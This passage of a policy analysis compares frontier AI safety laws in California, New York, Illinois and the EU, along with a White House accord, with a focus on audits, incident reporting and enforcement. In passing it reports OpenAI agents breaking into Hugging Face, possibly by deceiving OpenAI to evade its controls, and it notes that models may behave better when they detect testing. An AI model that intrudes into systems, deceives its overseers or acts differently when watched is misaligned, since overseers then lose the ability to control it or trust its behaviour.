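SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not mislead people about whether they have followed their frameworks. The ban doesn't apply to statements that were reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith. Anthropic's February risk report overlooked the platforms where contractors' chats ran without filters, and it would probably be judged on whether that omission was reasonable. Because good faith alone isn't a defence, developers have a reason to check their claims before publishing them.

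A large developer that breaks these rules, or its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A developer counts as large only if it had more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a single penalty is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The penalty clause doesn't mention smaller frontier developers, though they have some of the same duties.

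Employees may be the state's best source of information about a breach. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the public. They must report it to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, so the law doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators or journalists. An employee who speaks candidly to an embedded evaluator might therefore have to rely on other laws for protection. Two of the employees OpenAI dismissed in October believed they had lost their jobs over that kind of conversation, which OpenAI disputes.

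Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but the definition is narrow. OpenAI's agents injured no one when they broke into Hugging Face, so the duty to report that attack would probably depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed materially greater catastrophic risk.

### New York and the European Union

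New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the state laws share a core of published frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and registration with the state. New York permits broadly the same redactions as California, and developers choose any outside evaluators themselves. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the New York law contains no whistleblower protections.

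In the EU, by contrast, the regulator sees much more than the public. Under the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, signatories give the Commission's AI Office their frameworks and a detailed report on each model that may pose systemic risks. They publish summaries only when necessary to assess or reduce those risks, and may remove commercially sensitive material and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

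The code's commitments on outside testing also go further than the American laws. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. The developer picks the evaluators and explains the choice to the AI Office. If it uses none, it has to explain which exception applies. The second exception is understandable because there are so few evaluators, but a developer that offered them unattractive terms might easily claim it.

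When signatories update a framework, they record how and why it changed in a changelog and send the new version to the AI Office. The changelog is closer to Zhu's proposed list of changes than California's justification is, though it can still be incomplete.

NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that the EU's AI Act recommends outside evaluators but doesn't require them. This matches the Act, which lets developers comply in other ways. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice make a firmer commitment, but Meta refused to sign in 2025. The Commission can fine developers that breach the Act itself up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large company, that is far more than any American state can impose.

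### An annual audit in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Much of the act repeats the wording of California's law, including the $500 million revenue test, the 30-day rule for revisions and the permitted redactions, but it adds an audit requirement.

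Each year a large developer must hire a third party to check whether it has complied with the Act's section on frameworks and transparency. That section requires the developer to follow its own framework, so the auditor has to check what the developer does as well as its documents. The section also bans false statements about catastrophic risk, so on a natural reading the auditor should also check whether the developer's public claims were misleading, which is much harder than checking whether it published them on time.

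The developer chooses the auditor and pays for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other. The Act doesn't define a financial interest, so it isn't clear whether a joint business like the one between Accenture and Anthropic would count. The Act also doesn't limit how many years a developer can keep the same auditor.

Auditors get access to everything reasonably necessary for the work, including the unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can make them read it on its premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying. Their report must contain:

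- whether the developer substantially complied, with an explanation of any material deviations;
- a detailed assessment of its internal controls, including whether it has put senior people in charge and given them enough power;
- the names of everyone who worked on the audit, any conflicts of interest they have, and how the auditor managed those conflicts;
- the methods used and the kind of information reviewed; and
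- the lead auditor's signature.

Most of the items on this list would improve a system card, but the developer controls how much of the report others see. Within 30 days, it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Those officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact that version too, so the state isn't clearly entitled to read the full audit that the Act requires.

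Latham & Watkins puts the penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, enforced by the attorney general. Under the version proposed in May in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a developer would commit a violation by failing to get an audit. A bad audit result would not itself be a violation, but it could reveal that the developer had violated the law by breaking its own framework.

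Capitol News Illinois reported that, in response to concerns from Anthropic and others, legislators clarified who could be an auditor, what the audit should include and how to protect confidential information. Lawmakers also postponed the start of the audits from 2027 to 2028. A company that will face the audits has an interest in how they work, but clearer rules on auditors' qualifications probably also help readers of the audits.

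Starting in 2027, developers must file a disclosure statement with the state. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must list everyone who owns at least 5% of the developer. New York requires a similar statement from large developers. Both statements cover a developer's owners but not the people who write its safety documents.

### California's rules for auditors

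SB 813 started out as a much stronger bill. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes an early version in which private bodies would have certified AI models as safe. If a certified model then hurt someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. This would have given developers a strong motive to seek certification and an equally strong one to choose the most lenient certifier.

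The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), drops the presumption. A court may treat an audit done to a recognised standard as relevant evidence, but not as conclusive. By 2028 a state agency must set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. These organizations may charge market rates but can't accept payment that depends on their findings, and the company being assessed can't control them. Developers don't have to hire one, and Sen. Jerry McNerney's office called the framework voluntary when it announced that the governor had signed his bill.

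These organisations report each year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and any relevant changes to their funding, with the usual exceptions for secrets. The law doesn't require anyone to publish what the organisations find about a particular model. An organisation that misbehaves can lose its designation, but the law sets no fine.

AB 1405 regulates AI auditors. The official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a public registry that must open by January 2029, after which nobody can sell an audit covered by the law without registering. Auditors must turn down work if a financial, business, employment or other relationship could reasonably be expected to impair their independence, and they can't negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. An earlier draft barred them from working for the client for a year before and after the audit. The client receives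 a signed report. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry or refer the case to the attorney general.

Illinois requires frontier developers to be audited but does not license the auditors. California has decided to regulate auditors, although it does not require frontier developers to use them. Illinois auditors could eventually register in California, but the first Illinois audits may begin up to a year before California's registry opens.

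### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the accord with President Trump. According to NPR, they pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. Internal teams are also supposed to fix the problems found, under an independent board committee.

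The accord doesn't establish who is qualified to do the assessment, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two companies could fulfil the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. An assessor might accept a narrow scope, or might have helped design the safeguards it is judging. Desai describes the gap accurately, though she runs Schellman, which sells this kind of assessment and could gain business from stricter rules on who may do it.

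Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have hosted or signed up outside evaluators, but their chief executives had promised to do so before the accord. The other signatories haven't announced anything as detailed. Accountants have responded more quickly. Desai reports that the American accountants' institute and AIUC, which sets a standard for AI agents, now offer a joint assessment that combines a conventional examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests. It is designed for companies that sell AI agents, so a developer's framework for catastrophic risk would need something broader.

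The accord would not exempt a developer from the Illinois audit. Illinois lets companies comply through an equivalent federal rule only if that rule requires independent audits at least as strict as the state's own.

### Enforcement so far

In February 2026, within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project made the first prominent accusation under the law. It alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI was treating the model as "High" in hacking ability. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's own framework required extra safeguards at that level in case the model was misaligned, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

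OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It acknowledged that its framework's wording was ambiguous, but said it had meant to require those safeguards only for a model that could also act on its own over long periods. Its tests and internal experts indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't.

The attorney general's office wouldn't say whether it was investigating, and no public ruling or penalty appears to have followed. The allegation remains unproven, and nobody outside OpenAI and perhaps the state knows how strong the evidence is.

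The dispute shows a weakness in making companies obey rules they write themselves. A developer whose framework is vague can usually find a reading under which it complied, so a violation is harder to show than if the framework were precise. SB 53's good-faith exception covers statements, not failures to follow the framework, so a court could reject OpenAI's reading even if the company sincerely believed it. But the easiest way for a developer to avoid the next accusation is to loosen the commitment and publish a justification within 30 days.

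Illinois can't enforce its audit requirement until 2028, and New York's law isn't in force yet. The enforcement record is too short to show much about whether these laws work.

### Should outside audits be mandatory?

Evaluators who depend on invitations often have to accept whatever access developers give them. NPR reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release but got four. Under the standard SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

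Illinois law won't solve SecureBio's problem, because the auditors it requires check compliance and have no explicit right to test a model. But they will have a legal right to the documents they need, and a developer can't avoid handing those over by waiting for a more agreeable reviewer.

One objection to mandatory audits is that nobody knows how to do them yet. Auditors in Illinois must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but hardly any exist for frontier AI. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is notoriously difficult to build AI tests that reliably measure what assessors want them to, and that experts disagree about the main risks. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that tests are becoming less accurate as systems get more complex. Models may also notice that they are being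 tested and behave better.

This is a strong reason not to make auditors certify that a model is safe. A legally required certificate would look authoritative even if the science behind it was poor. The objection is much weaker against checking whether a developer ran the tests it promised, whether the right officer approved the release, and whether the published results match the internal ones. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) similarly describes the Illinois law as a move from documenting a process to showing that it works as intended. Anthropic already commissions a check on its main procedures roughly once a year, so such checks are evidently possible.

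The more worrying objection is that audits will become a formality. Illinois developers will choose and pay their auditors, as the factories in Gujarat did. The Gujarat auditors reported 7% of factories as over the limit when 59% were, so they caught at most about 12% of the offenders (7 ÷ 59).

Suppose AI auditors caught 12% of developers that had broken their frameworks and never wrongly accused one that had complied. A developer in breach would get a clean audit 88% of the time, so a clean audit would raise the odds that a developer had complied by a factor of only 1 ÷ 0.88, or about 1.14. If auditors caught 80% of breaches, the factor would be 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5. The law can require audits, but their value to readers depends almost entirely on the detection rate, which counting completed audits doesn't show.

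Illinois law provides some protection against lenient auditing. An auditor's pay can't depend on the result, and a named person has to sign the audit. An auditor who clears a developer shortly before a scandal will also find it hard to win other clients.

The state could hire a second team each year to redo part of a few randomly chosen audits, as the repeat measurements in Gujarat did. It could also assign the auditors itself and require the developer to hand over the full report. Only developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to pay, so the cost wouldn't fall on small companies. An annual audit of past conduct also needn't delay a release.

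Vague frameworks are harder to fix, because no auditor can find that a developer broke a promise to "test as appropriate". Mandatory audits also give developers another reason to write promises like that. Illinois auditors can recommend improvements to a developer's policies for complying with the law, and they could use that power to list the commitments that are too vague to check. Developers wouldn't have to act on the list, but readers would know which promises the audit hadn't really covered.
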